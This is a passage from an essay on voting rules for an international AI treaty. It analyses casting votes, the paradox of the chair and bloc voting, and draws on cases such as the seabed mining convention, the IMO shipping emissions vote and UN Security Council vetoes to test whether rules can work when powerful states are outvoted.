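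Companies can buy shares but cannot vote, and Forethought's proposal does not specify whether "two thirds" means two thirds of all shares or of the shares that carry votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale, only 77% of the shares could carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of those, just over two thirds. The same would be true before the project had sold any of the 23%.

| How the two thirds is counted | US share | Whose votes the US still needs |
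|---|---|---|
| All shares count, but only the founders vote | 52% | All eight other founders |
| All shares count, and countries vote them all | 52% | Any members with 14⅔ points |
| The 23% on sale does not count | 67.5% | None |

The same percentages can therefore require unanimity among the founders or let one state decide alone. In the last case, the only voting rule still limiting the United States would be the separate count of founders, which the draft treaty leaves out.

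### How a tie-breaker can lose

A tie-breaking vote can even hurt the state that holds it. The game theorist Robin Farquharson showed how in *Theory of Voting* (1969), and the result is now called the paradox of the chair.

Suppose the three chip-making states, here called Corvia, Delmont and Estria, must choose a response to Belmark's breach. Each has one vote, and the option with the most votes wins. If all three options get one vote, Corvia, as chair, decides. Their preferences form a cycle:

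| State | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvia (chair) | Chip ban | Inspection | Warning |
| Delmont | Warning | Chip ban | Inspection |
| Estria | Inspection | Warning | Chip ban |

If everyone votes for their first choice, there is a three-way tie and Corvia gets its ban. But the states know each other's preferences and can reason ahead:

1. Corvia's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and then whatever it votes for wins. It can do no better than vote for the ban.
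2. Delmont can see this. The ban will win unless Delmont and Estria agree on something else. Delmont would like that to be a warning and would hate it to be an inspection, so it votes for a warning.
3. Estria can see both of these. If it votes for an inspection, there is a tie and Corvia imposes the ban, which is Estria's last choice. If it votes for a warning, the warning wins by two votes to one. It votes for the warning.

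Corvia gets its worst result because the others know how it will use its power and combine against it. It would have done better with another state in the chair. The same reasoning leads to an inspection if Delmont is the chair, and to the ban Corvia wanted if Estria is. According to Brams, Felsenthal and Maoz, Farquharson showed that a chair with both a regular vote and a tie-breaking vote may do worse than with the regular vote alone.

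The result requires at least three options, so it does not apply to whether Belmark broke the treaty. The states' preferences must also form a cycle, which happens in only 12 of the 216 ways three states can rank three options. If Estria preferred a ban to a warning, it would have no reason to help Delmont, and Corvia would get its ban. Estria and Delmont must know what everyone wants and be willing to vote against their own first choice. Corvia must also be unable to commit itself. If it could credibly promise to vote for an inspection, Estria would join it, and Corvia would get its second choice.

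There is also some doubt that rational states must reach the bad result. Farquharson found it by repeatedly ruling out votes that could never help and might hurt, a method some game theorists distrust. *The Trembling Chairman Paradox* (Alós-Ferrer, 2022) tests whether the result holds when voters occasionally make mistakes. If any mistake is possible, two outcomes are stable, and the chair gets its favourite option in one of them. If voters make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, only the paradoxical outcome is stable. The paradox is a reason to doubt that a casting vote always helps its holder, but it depends too much on assumptions about mistakes to reassure states that fear the chair.

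### When states vote in blocs

The coin-toss model assumes governments have no allies, and it fails even for ordinary elections. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx note that none of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century was a tie, though about 500 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the model against American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters. The model makes it inversely proportional to the square root of that number, and so greatly overstates how often votes are decisive in large electorates.

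An experiment reported in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* gave the indices more support. People with different numbers of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms, in conditions meant to remove political influences other than vote trading. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while vote shares did not. This suggests that the indices can describe the bargaining advantage that voting rules create by themselves, although alliances, debts and old quarrels also affect bargaining between governments.

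Bloc voting can make a casting vote decisive very rarely or very often. If the 27 EU members voted together and the other 165 states in the meeting of 192 tossed coins, the chance of a tie would fall from 5.8% to about 0.7%. If two rival blocs of 80 always opposed each other and the other 32 states tossed coins, the chance would rise to 14%. If the two opposing blocs had 96 states each, every vote would tie and the chair would decide it.

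The US Senate in 2001 was close to the last case. Republicans and Democrats had 50 seats each, and the vice president, who votes only to break ties, gave the Republicans control. If each senator had voted by coin toss, the vice president would have decided about 8% of votes, the same share as any senator. Republican control ended within months, when one Republican senator left the party and began to sit with the Democrats.

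The enforcing states could also gain power by voting as a bloc, which would require no special right in the treaty. In a council of nine that decides by simple majority, each member has a 27% chance of casting a vote that changes the outcome if all vote independently. If the three chip makers agree to vote together, following whatever two of them want, each one's chance rises to 39% and that of each of the other six falls to 16%.

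Deadlock-breaking authority also depends on blocs, though less than the casting vote does. Under a two-thirds rule, the UN's November vote would have been a deadlock, and a state with this authority would have decided it. That state would have had nothing to decide in February, when the vote was 117 to 2. A united Group of 77, with more than 130 members, could reach two thirds of the UN on its own.

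Unlike a casting vote, a permanent member's veto, the American share at the IMF and a 52% majority each guarantee their holder a result however the other members vote. A negotiator can judge those powers from the treaty text, but needs to know who will vote with whom to judge a casting vote.

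## What happens when powerful states are outvoted

A state that loses a vote does not have to accept the result. Many people who want the enforcing states to decide AI disputes therefore claim that an international rule fails unless those states have agreed to it, so a majority gains nothing by outvoting them.

A powerful state can resist being outvoted in several ways. A chip-making state that expected to lose a vote on banning chip sales to Belmark could refuse to join the treaty. If it had already joined, it could keep selling chips to Belmark after the ban passed. It could also threaten tariffs against every member that supported the ban, and if enough of them gave way, the ban would fail. Each kind of resistance needs its own remedy. Better terms may persuade a state to join, for example, but they don't protect a small country from threats over its vote.

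Four disputes since 1982 show these reactions:

| Dispute | Vote | Main reaction of the outvoted states |
|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed mining, 1982 | 130 to 4 | Refused to join |
| Telecommunications treaty, 2012 | 77 to 33 on one clause | Refused to sign |
| Limits for a drug in meat, 2012 | 69 to 67 | Refused to apply the standard |
| Price on shipping emissions, 2025 | 63 to 16 | Put pressure on other voters |

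### Staying out of the seabed authority

Lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt and copper cover parts of the deep Pacific floor, outside any country's waters. In 1982 a UN conference produced the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which set up the International Seabed Authority to license mining there and share the proceeds. The conference had worked by consensus for years, but the United States asked for a vote on the final text. Adoption needed yes votes from two thirds of the states voting and from a majority of those taking part in the conference. The convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 states abstaining, including Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union. The United States voted no, as did Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, whose reasons were unrelated to mining.

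The United States objected that the convention capped production and would make mining companies sell their technology to the authority's own mining enterprise. It also objected that a later conference could change the mining rules by a three-quarters majority and bind the states that disagreed. It had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980. In 1984 it issued four exploration licences under that law and agreed with seven other industrial states to avoid overlapping claims. France and Japan signed the convention but did not ratify it, while Britain and West Germany did not sign.

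By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect a year later, nearly all from developing countries. The authority was therefore about to open without most of the states that had the money and technology to mine. Negotiators had been working on a compromise since 1990, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions.

The compromise changed how the authority's council of 36 states votes. Four of the largest consumers of the metals form one chamber, four of the largest investors in seabed mining form another, and four of the main exporters form a third. The developing countries elected to the remaining seats make up the fourth. If the council cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three of the four investors can therefore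 stop a decision that the other 33 members support. Under the treaty, a chamber whose members all abstain does not block a decision, although Forethought describes the rule as requiring every chamber to vote in favour.

The compromise that makes new restrictions easy to block also makes recommended mining projects hard to stop. Once the authority's technical commission recommends an application, the council has to approve it unless two thirds vote to reject it, including a majority in every chamber, so two of the four investors can save an application by voting against rejection.

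Most industrial states then joined. Germany did so in 1994, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. The convention now has about 170 members. This is strong evidence that powerful states can make a majority rewrite a rule by staying away. It is weaker evidence that they needed the power to block decisions before they would join, because the compromise also dropped the forced sale of technology, the production caps and the binding amendments. The Cold War had ended, too, and low metal prices had given states less reason to dispute the mines.

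The United States signed the compromise, which reserved it a seat among the consumers, but has never joined the treaty. Forethought tentatively blames the lack of weighted voting. But the American government had accepted the chambers, and the obstacle since then has been the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. In 2012, 34 of the 100 senators opposed the treaty, just enough to block it. A voting rule that satisfies a government may not satisfy the legislature that has to approve the treaty.

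For three decades the American absence made little practical difference, because nobody mined the deep seabed commercially. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing under the 1980 law, including for international waters. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. Other subsidiaries of the firm already held exploration contracts from the authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga.

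NOAA, the American ocean agency, later certified the firm's application to explore. That was the first such certification since Trump took office, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a statement by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that sued over the certification in September. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a second company, Deep Sea Minerals, had cleared an earlier stage in June. NOAA expected to decide by mid-December 2026 whether The Metals Company could explore and mine, according to *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026).

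The United States also awarded exploration leases in November 2026 for 31.5 million acres of its own federal waters (Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). The authority has no jurisdiction over those waters.

The United States argues that every country is free to mine the seabed beyond national waters, and that a convention the US never joined cannot take that freedom away. Critics such as James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, reply that American licences let companies bypass the UN's protections. Whoever is right about the law, a state that hasn't joined a treaty can license companies from countries that have. A government that stayed out of the treaty on training runs could do the same for AI companies.

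### Refusing to sign in Dubai

In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telephone and radio networks, held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on how countries connect their networks and charge each other for calls. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted to extend the treaty to parts of the internet. The United States and most European governments feared this would encourage state control of what people do online.

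The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, had promised to proceed by consensus. But on 13 December Iran asked for a vote on a clause on member states' right of access to international telecommunication services. A simple majority was enough, and the clause passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States announced soon afterwards that it would not sign the treaty.

The often quoted conference result of 89 to 55 counts signatures, not votes. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign on the last day, 89 did. The other 55 included the United States, Japan, India and the members of the EU, though some of these governments only wanted time to consult at home.

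The revised treaty took effect in January 2015 for the states that accepted it, while the 1988 version still applies to the others. The majority therefore lost the main benefit of a telecommunications treaty, a single set of rules for everyone. Dropping the disputed clause might not have prevented this split, since the United States had also objected to articles on spam and network security and to a resolution about the internet. Two expert groups that the ITU set up later could not agree on whether to revise the treaty again.

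Dubai is a weak test of whether a rule can work without powerful states. The revised text contained few duties that anyone could visibly break, and internet companies mostly connect their networks under private contracts. Those networks might have run in much the same way even if all 193 ITU members had signed.

### Keeping a ban on ractopamine

Ractopamine is a drug that makes pigs and cattle produce leaner meat. In July 2012 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards for two UN agencies, voted on safe limits for the drug in meat. The limits needed only a majority of the votes cast, and members approved them in a secret ballot by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions. The limit for muscle was 10 parts per billion.

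Powerful states were on both sides. The United States wanted the limits because its farmers used the drug, while the EU and China, which had banned the drug, opposed them. The standard did not oblige any country to admit the meat, but it gave exporters a legal argument against the bans. Under WTO rules, a food rule that follows a Codex standard is presumed lawful, and a country with a stricter rule may have to justify it scientifically.

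The EU and China kept their bans, and Russia began demanding proof that imported meat was free of the drug later that year. Exporters have not won a WTO ruling against any of these bans. A similar dispute suggests why they might not seek one. In 1995 Codex approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, and the EU kept its ban. The United States won a WTO case over it and raised tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year from 1999. The tariffs did not end the ban, and in 2009 the two sides settled on a larger European quota for beef produced without the hormones.

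American producers eventually adapted more than the countries with bans did. By early 2020 Smithfield, JBS and Tyson, three of the largest American pork companies, had stopped accepting pigs raised on ractopamine so they could sell to China. The vote had some effect where a government was undecided. Within weeks of it, Taiwan's parliament, under American pressure to admit more beef, allowed residues up to the same limit of 10 parts per billion.

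An enforcing state can easily resist a standard like this because the standard requires it to open its own market, which nobody else can do for it. The three chip makers could just as easily resist a vote ordering them to sell chips to a country they distrusted. A vote restricting their own use of chips would be harder to enforce against them, but other countries could at least refuse to buy the resulting AI services.

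### How pressure stopped the shipping vote

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates it, drew up a plan called the Net-Zero Framework, which would set limits on emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded them. The plan needed to pass three stages:

1. Approval sends the text to governments and needs a simple majority of the states voting yes or no.
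2. Adoption needs two thirds of the members of the pollution treaty who are present and vote.
3. An adopted rule takes effect by default. It fails only if a third of the treaty's members object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

In April 2025 the plan passed the first stage by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Third Session* (2025). China, India, Japan, Brazil and every EU member on the voting list supported it. Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran were among those that voted against it. Seven Pacific island states abstained, and Tuvalu, speaking for them and others, said the plan was too weak. The United States, which had left the talks, was not on the voting list.

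Saudi Arabia had asked for a roll call, so IMO recorded how each state voted. The record mattered later, because a government can't punish supporters without knowing who they are. Nobody could have reliably identified the supporters in the ractopamine vote, because that ballot was secret.

In August 2025 four members of the American cabinet said the United States would not accept an environmental agreement that "unduly or unfairly burdens" it (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). In October three of them listed measures the government was considering against countries that supported the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, including port fees, visa limits for ships' crews and sanctions on officials. The day before the vote, Trump called on IMO members to vote no, Marine Link reported. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* mentions growing reports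 of bullying at the meeting.

On 17 October Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, and Saudi Arabia responded with a motion to adjourn for a year. IMO's lawyers advised that a procedural motion had to be voted on first, according to *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, by the environmental network Seas At Risk. The motion needed only a simple majority. It passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight states absent (Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*), so members never voted on the plan itself.

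China had voted for the plan in April and now voted for delay, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea had supported the plan in April and now abstained. Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* (2025) also names the Bahamas, India, Panama and the Philippines among the former supporters that backed the delay or abstained. It lists Malaysia and Thailand too, but both had voted no in April, so they had not changed sides.

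The threats probably explain part of this shift. Fees at American ports would hurt states with large merchant fleets, and visa limits would hurt the Philippines, which supplies many of the world's seafarers. But some delegations told the meeting that they did not want to adopt a charge before the guidelines for applying it were finished, and Herbert Engineering concludes that nobody knows how much politics influenced them. China's change is also hard to attribute to fear of visa rules.

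The plan might have failed in October even without the motion to delay it. If all 49 opponents of delay and all 21 abstainers had voted for adoption, and the other 57 had voted no, it would have had 70 of 127 votes, 15 short of the 85 it needed. But some of those who wanted a delay might have supported the plan if forced to choose, and voting on the delay first had the advantage of avoiding that choice.

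The United States had no formal means of stopping the plan alone. Ships under its flag make up about 1% of world tonnage, far below the half that objectors would need. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, where many foreign owners register their ships, have more than two fifths between them. The treaty's safeguard for shipping states therefore gave great weight to three small countries, and the United States had to rely on other governments' votes.

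IMO (2025) announced that members would use the year to work towards consensus, but American pressure continued. *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that in February 2026 US officials were drafting a cable to warn dozens of countries against a charge on shipping emissions. Nearly 100 delegations spoke at a meeting that ended on 1 May. *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (IMO, 2026) quotes the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, as saying afterwards that the talks were "back on track, but we have to rebuild trust". There was no vote, but *Progress with Net Zero Framework*, by the shipmasters' federation IFSMA, counted 55 countries that spoke for keeping the plan and 51 that spoke for reopening or weakening it.

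IMO had set aside 4 December 2026 to resume the adjourned session, the only one that could adopt the plan. Its regular committee took over that day instead, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). By then, several governments were arguing that a compulsory payment did not belong in the pollution treaty. Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a result could make it harder to agree on guidelines and certification later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

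The committee approved an outline for a new text that weakens the plan, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). A single target would replace the original two, at least at first. Owners who missed it could invest in cleaner shipping and earn a return, instead of paying into a fund, as the original plan would have required. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first intended, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Governments will negotiate the details in April 2027. Tonga complained that the outline was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

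Supporters blame a small minority for the delay. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries backed the core design and that "a handful" thwarted progress. IFSMA's count of 55 to 51 in the spring suggests a much closer split. It is therefore unclear whether a few powerful states defeated a majority in 2026 or the majority had become too small to adopt anything.

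Shipping still faces a carbon price in the EU despite the failure of the global plan. Since 2024 the EU has charged for emissions from large ships that call at its ports, including half of the emissions from voyages to and from countries outside the EU. It can do this because it controls access to a large market, which supports part of the claim about enforcing states. But the EU's charge also shows that one group of powerful states can enforce a rule that another group opposes.

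### Rules that took hold anyway

A counterexample comes from the same shipping body, which adopted efficiency standards for new ships in July 2011 by 49 votes to 5, under the same two-thirds rule. China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia voted against them. The standards took effect in January 2013, and Chinese yards, which build more ships than any other country's, now build to them. A ship without the right certificate could have trouble entering foreign ports, so the yards had reason to comply whatever their government had wanted. But the United States was on the winning side that time, and the standards cost less than a charge on emissions would.

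The landmine treaty is a harder case for the claim, because the three strongest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, did not join. In September 1997 negotiators in Oslo agreed to ban mines that explode when a person steps on them. The United States wanted an exception for Korea and more time to comply, and withdrew its proposals when the others refused. In December 122 states signed the treaty, and it took effect in 1999.

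Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines. More than 50 countries once made such mines, and about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, though the end of some wars and the clearing of old minefields also contributed. The United States announced in 2014 that it would stop using these mines outside Korea. The treaty does not fully explain American restraint, because Congress had already stopped exports in 1992, and later presidents changed the policy several times.

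Recent withdrawals from the treaty fit the opposing view better. Russia, which is not a member, has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022, and the United States agreed in 2024 to supply them to Ukraine. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five of Russia's neighbours (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

A similar campaign against nuclear weapons has had much less effect. In 2017 the states negotiating a ban adopted it by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and none has joined or disarmed. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, also won a vote at the UN and then failed without Soviet agreement. Who owns the weapons explains the difference from landmines more than the voting does. Dozens of ordinary states had landmines,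 so each one that joined the ban destroyed some, while the states that voted to ban nuclear weapons had none to give up.

Some rules also survive direct pressure. In 1998 governments adopted the treaty for the International Criminal Court by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States and China voted against it. The United States later threatened to cut military aid to members that would not promise to protect Americans from the court. Many governments agreed, but the court, which opened in 2002, has still convicted militia leaders. It has had far less success with suspects whom powerful states protect. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, remains free despite the court's 2023 warrant for his arrest.

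These cases suggest that a rule needs a powerful state's consent only when that state is the main source of the conduct the rule targets, or when only that state can impose the penalty. A limit on the largest training runs would depend heavily on the states that host them. But a ban on using AI to choose which civilians the police arrest could protect people in every country that adopted it, even if the largest powers refused.

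### What evidence would settle the question

Famous disputes are a poor sample for testing whether rules fail without the consent of enforcing states, because people remember them for the resistance of powerful states. A fairer test would start with every binding decision that an international body adopted by recorded vote over a large economy's objection, including dull ones such as the 2011 ship standards. Researchers would compare behavior before and after each decision, both among states bound by the rule and among those outside it. If members changed their conduct about as much when a large economy objected as when it agreed, the general claim would be wrong. If they changed it substantially only when the objector was unimportant to the rule, that would support the narrower claim.

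Such a study would still miss the rules that majorities never put to a vote because they expected defiance. The shipping plan, for example, would not have appeared in a list of votes from December 2026. Withdrawn drafts, and the reasons their sponsors gave at the time, would help fill the gap.

The effect of pressure on voters is easier to test separately. Researchers could compare how each state voted on the shipping plan in April and October 2025, and check whether those most exposed to American port fees, visa limits and tariffs changed their positions most. They would have to compare states with similar fleets and oil interests. If exposure made no difference, the unfinished guidelines would be a more likely explanation. In a 2007 study of the American campaign against the criminal court, the political scientist Judith Kelley found that governments that valued the court and the rule of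 law were more likely to refuse the promise. This suggests pressure has limits, but the court's members had already ratified its treaty, whereas the shipping plan's supporters had not yet adopted anything.

Seabed mining could soon test whether a powerful state can avoid a convention's rules by refusing to join. Under the convention, members must not recognise rights to minerals extracted outside its rules. If The Metals Company gets its American permit and starts mining, it will need ships, a smelter and buyers. It has been working with a smelter in Japan, which is a member. Japan and other members could enforce the rule against the wishes of the United States by refusing to handle the metal. If they buy it instead, the authority will have little power over any company with an American licence.

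## How powerful states use a deciding vote

None of the outvoted states in those disputes had a special right to decide them. Opponents of giving enforcing states that right expect them to favor themselves and their allies, whatever the evidence. Very few international bodies let one government break ties, so this objection is hard to test directly. The closest evidence comes from the UN Security Council, where each of five states can block a decision, and from international lenders, where a few large shareholders have most of the influence.

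### When the accused can vote

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes under Chapter VI, which lets the Council investigate disputes and recommend peaceful ways to end them. The requirement does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council can order sanctions or authorise force. A permanent member that attacks a neighbour should therefore abstain from a vote recommending peace talks, but it can veto sanctions against itself.

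In 1945, the sponsors of the UN Charter argued that no great power should have to act on a decision it opposed. But nobody expects an accused state to help punish itself, and the argument does not justify letting that state veto punishment by others. A better explanation for this veto is that punishing a great power could start a world war.

Even the limited duty to abstain has almost disappeared. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, counts eight occasions between 1946 and 1951 when members obeyed the rule. It also cites a scholar who found 16 between 1952 and 1990 when they did not. Argentina obeyed it in 1960, when the Council discussed Israel's seizure of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann on Argentine soil. Russia broke it in March 2014 by vetoing a draft resolution that would have declared the planned referendum in Crimea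 invalid. No other Council member mentioned the rule when explaining its vote. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have worried that someone would one day apply the rule to them.

The rule is also easy to avoid. The Charter does not define a "party" or a "dispute", so a government can call the matter a "situation" and vote anyway. Council members often leave it unclear which chapter a draft falls under, sometimes on purpose, because vagueness helps them agree. In November 2025, nine speakers from outside the Council asked its members to follow the rule, and no Council member joined the request.

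### What the vetoes protected

The permanent members of the UN Security Council had cast 320 vetoes by 7 April 2026, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Russia has since cast at least two more and China at least one.

| State | Vetoes | Since 1990 | What they often protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 156 | 42 | Syria's government and Russia's own actions in Ukraine; 51 vetoes blocked applications for UN membership |
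| United States | 94 | 27 | Israel, more than any other state |
| Britain | 30 | 0 | White minority rule in Southern Rhodesia and South Africa |
| China | 22 | 19 | Syria's government, always together with Russia |
| France | 18 | 0 | South Africa, including its occupation of Namibia |

This record largely supports the objection. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, and China joined it on ten. In December 1989 Britain and France helped the United States block a draft condemning the American invasion of Panama.

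Even so, the totals partly reflect how often a state was outnumbered. The United States cast no vetoes before 1970, when it could usually count on a friendly majority at the UN, while the Soviet Union cast many. After decolonisation brought in new members, the United States began to use its veto more than anyone else. Britain and France have not used theirs since the Panama vote. They may be showing restraint, or they may rarely need a veto because the American one protects their main interests. The Western powers also did not always shield governments they had ties to. They let the Council impose sanctions on Southern Rhodesia and an arms embargo on South Africa, both under white minority rule.

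Vetoes have stopped roughly one proposal for every ten resolutions passed by the UN Security Council, which adopted its 2,774th resolution in February 2025. But governments often drop or weaken a draft when they expect a veto, and these cases leave few written records. Security Council Report says veto threats prevented meaningful action in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan.

### Ending an inspection by veto

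A veto can end an arrangement that expires unless members renew it. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal of an expert panel monitoring UN sanctions on Iran. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the panel. Russia argued that the panel had no legal basis because the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme had ended in October 2025.

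In March 2024 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea, while it was firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine. Eleven states later set up their own team to do the panel's work, but it does not have the panel's standing as a UN body.

Expiry can also produce a result that nobody proposed. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes two votes in October 2026 on Western Sahara, which Morocco claims. Russia vetoed an American draft that would have backed Moroccan sovereignty and closed the UN's peacekeeping mission the following April. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then failed with three votes. The mission's mandate ran out the next day, after 35 years.

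If members of an AI treaty had to renew the inspectors' mandate every year, any state with a veto could end inspections. If the mandate instead continued until members voted to end it, a state that wanted inspections could use its veto to protect them.

### Nicaragua's unenforced judgment

The clearest case of a state using its veto to escape a ruling came in 1986. The United States had armed and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and had mines laid in Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The United States denied that the court had jurisdiction and stopped taking part after the judges decided in November 1984 that it did.

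In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (27 June 1986), the International Court of Justice found by 12 votes to 3 that the United States had unlawfully intervened and used force, and rejected its claim of collective self-defence. The court told the United States to stop and to pay compensation. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented on these points with his British and Japanese colleagues, but he voted against his own country over its failure to warn ships about the mines.

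Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every member promises to comply with the court's rulings in cases to which it is a party, and the winner can turn to the Security Council if the loser does not comply. Nicaragua did so. In October 1986, five Council members proposed a resolution calling for "full and immediate compliance". Eleven members voted for it, three abstained and the United States vetoed it. The vote had been the same in July, when the United States vetoed a similar draft, according to the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986*.

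The American ambassador, Vernon Walters, gave his reasons in the debate, which is printed in the UN Security Council's *Provisional verbatim record of the two thousand seven hundred and eighteenth meeting* (1986). He said that no court could give itself jurisdiction by asserting it, and that the draft ignored the Sandinistas' responsibility for the conflict. He also complained that some critics did not themselves accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Britain had no legal objection to the draft but abstained, saying Nicaragua had largely caused its own troubles.

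The court had already rejected the argument about jurisdiction, and its statute gives it the final word on that question. The veto let the United States reargue the point in a body where it could not lose. Article 27(3) did not clearly bar it from voting, because the article's abstention rule covers decisions under the chapter on peaceful settlement, and Article 94 is in a different chapter.

Still, the veto may have mattered less than it seems. The draft resolution contained no penalty, and no other state was going to force the United States to comply. In November the General Assembly called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, with little effect. Nicaragua never received compensation, and in 1991 a new government withdrew the case. An AI treaty that denied chip-making states a veto would have the same difficulty enforcing a ruling against one of them.

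### The argument that vetoes prevent war

Defenders of the veto say it keeps the UN from going to war with a great power. Without it, nine members could authorise force against Russia, China or one of their allies. The Korean War comes closest to testing this argument. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and could not veto the response. The Council recommended that members help South Korea, and within months a UN command was fighting Chinese troops. But the United States had ordered its own forces into action before that recommendation, so a Soviet veto might not have prevented the war.

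No two permanent members of the UN Security Council have fought each other openly since the Korean War. This fits the argument that the veto helps prevent such wars, but nuclear weapons could explain it just as well. Vetoes also do not stop states from using force without the Council's authorisation. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without seeking that authorisation because its members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it.

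Even if this defence of the veto is right, it covers only decisions that could lead to war. China's 1972 veto of UN membership for Bangladesh, for example, did not prevent a war. In an AI treaty, the argument would support a veto over bombing a data centre, but it would hardly support one over counting the operations in a training run.

Russia has also argued that the veto makes members compromise. In July 2022 it vetoed what was in effect a one-year renewal of UN aid deliveries into Syria from Turkey. A few days later the Council agreed on six months, the period Russia had proposed. The members did reach a deal, but the threat of expiry gave Russia most of what it wanted.

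### Making states explain a veto

Since April 2022 the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. Liechtenstein led the campaign for the rule, and 83 states sponsored it, including the United States, Britain and France. The Assembly cannot overturn a veto, but it invites the Council to report on it and lets the state that cast it speak early in the debate.

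The Assembly held 13 of these debates by the end of 2025. Every state that cast a veto spoke, although the rule does not require it. There is little sign that the prospect of a debate has deterred vetoes. Vetoes blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Without the rule there might have been more, since wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan gave the Council more to disagree about. After the Iran veto, the Assembly's president said that the debates "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

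In 2016, after repeated Security Council vetoes on Syria, the UN General Assembly created a body to collect evidence of crimes there for use in later trials. The body could not order anyone to hand over suspects, but it allowed the UN to gather evidence despite the vetoes. An AI treaty could likewise let its full membership open an inquiry when the enforcing states block one.

### Buying votes with aid and loans

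A state that cannot decide alone may still pay for the votes it needs. The Security Council's ten elected seats allow a good test of this because a country holds one for two years and cannot be re-elected immediately, so its vote becomes valuable and then loses that value on a known date.

In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) used American aid figures from 1946 to 2001 to compare what developing countries received on and off the Council. On average, American economic and military aid rose by 59% when a country joined the Council, and development aid from the UN rose by 8%. For a typical developing country, that meant about $16 million more from the United States and $1 million more from the UN, according to an article kept by the Global Policy Forum.

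Kuziemko and Werker use timing to test whether countries might get more aid because a Security Council seat draws attention to their needs, or because they were already becoming more prominent. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to the Council and fell back almost as soon as its term ended, though its needs had presumably not changed. The increase was also larger in years when the Council faced major decisions. Most of the increase in UN aid came from UNICEF, the children's agency, where the United States has long had great influence.

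By the Shapley-Shubik index, elected members of the UN Security Council have so little power that their votes would hardly be worth buying. The extra aid they received suggests that the United States valued their votes far more highly, since even a state with a veto needs nine votes to pass a resolution.

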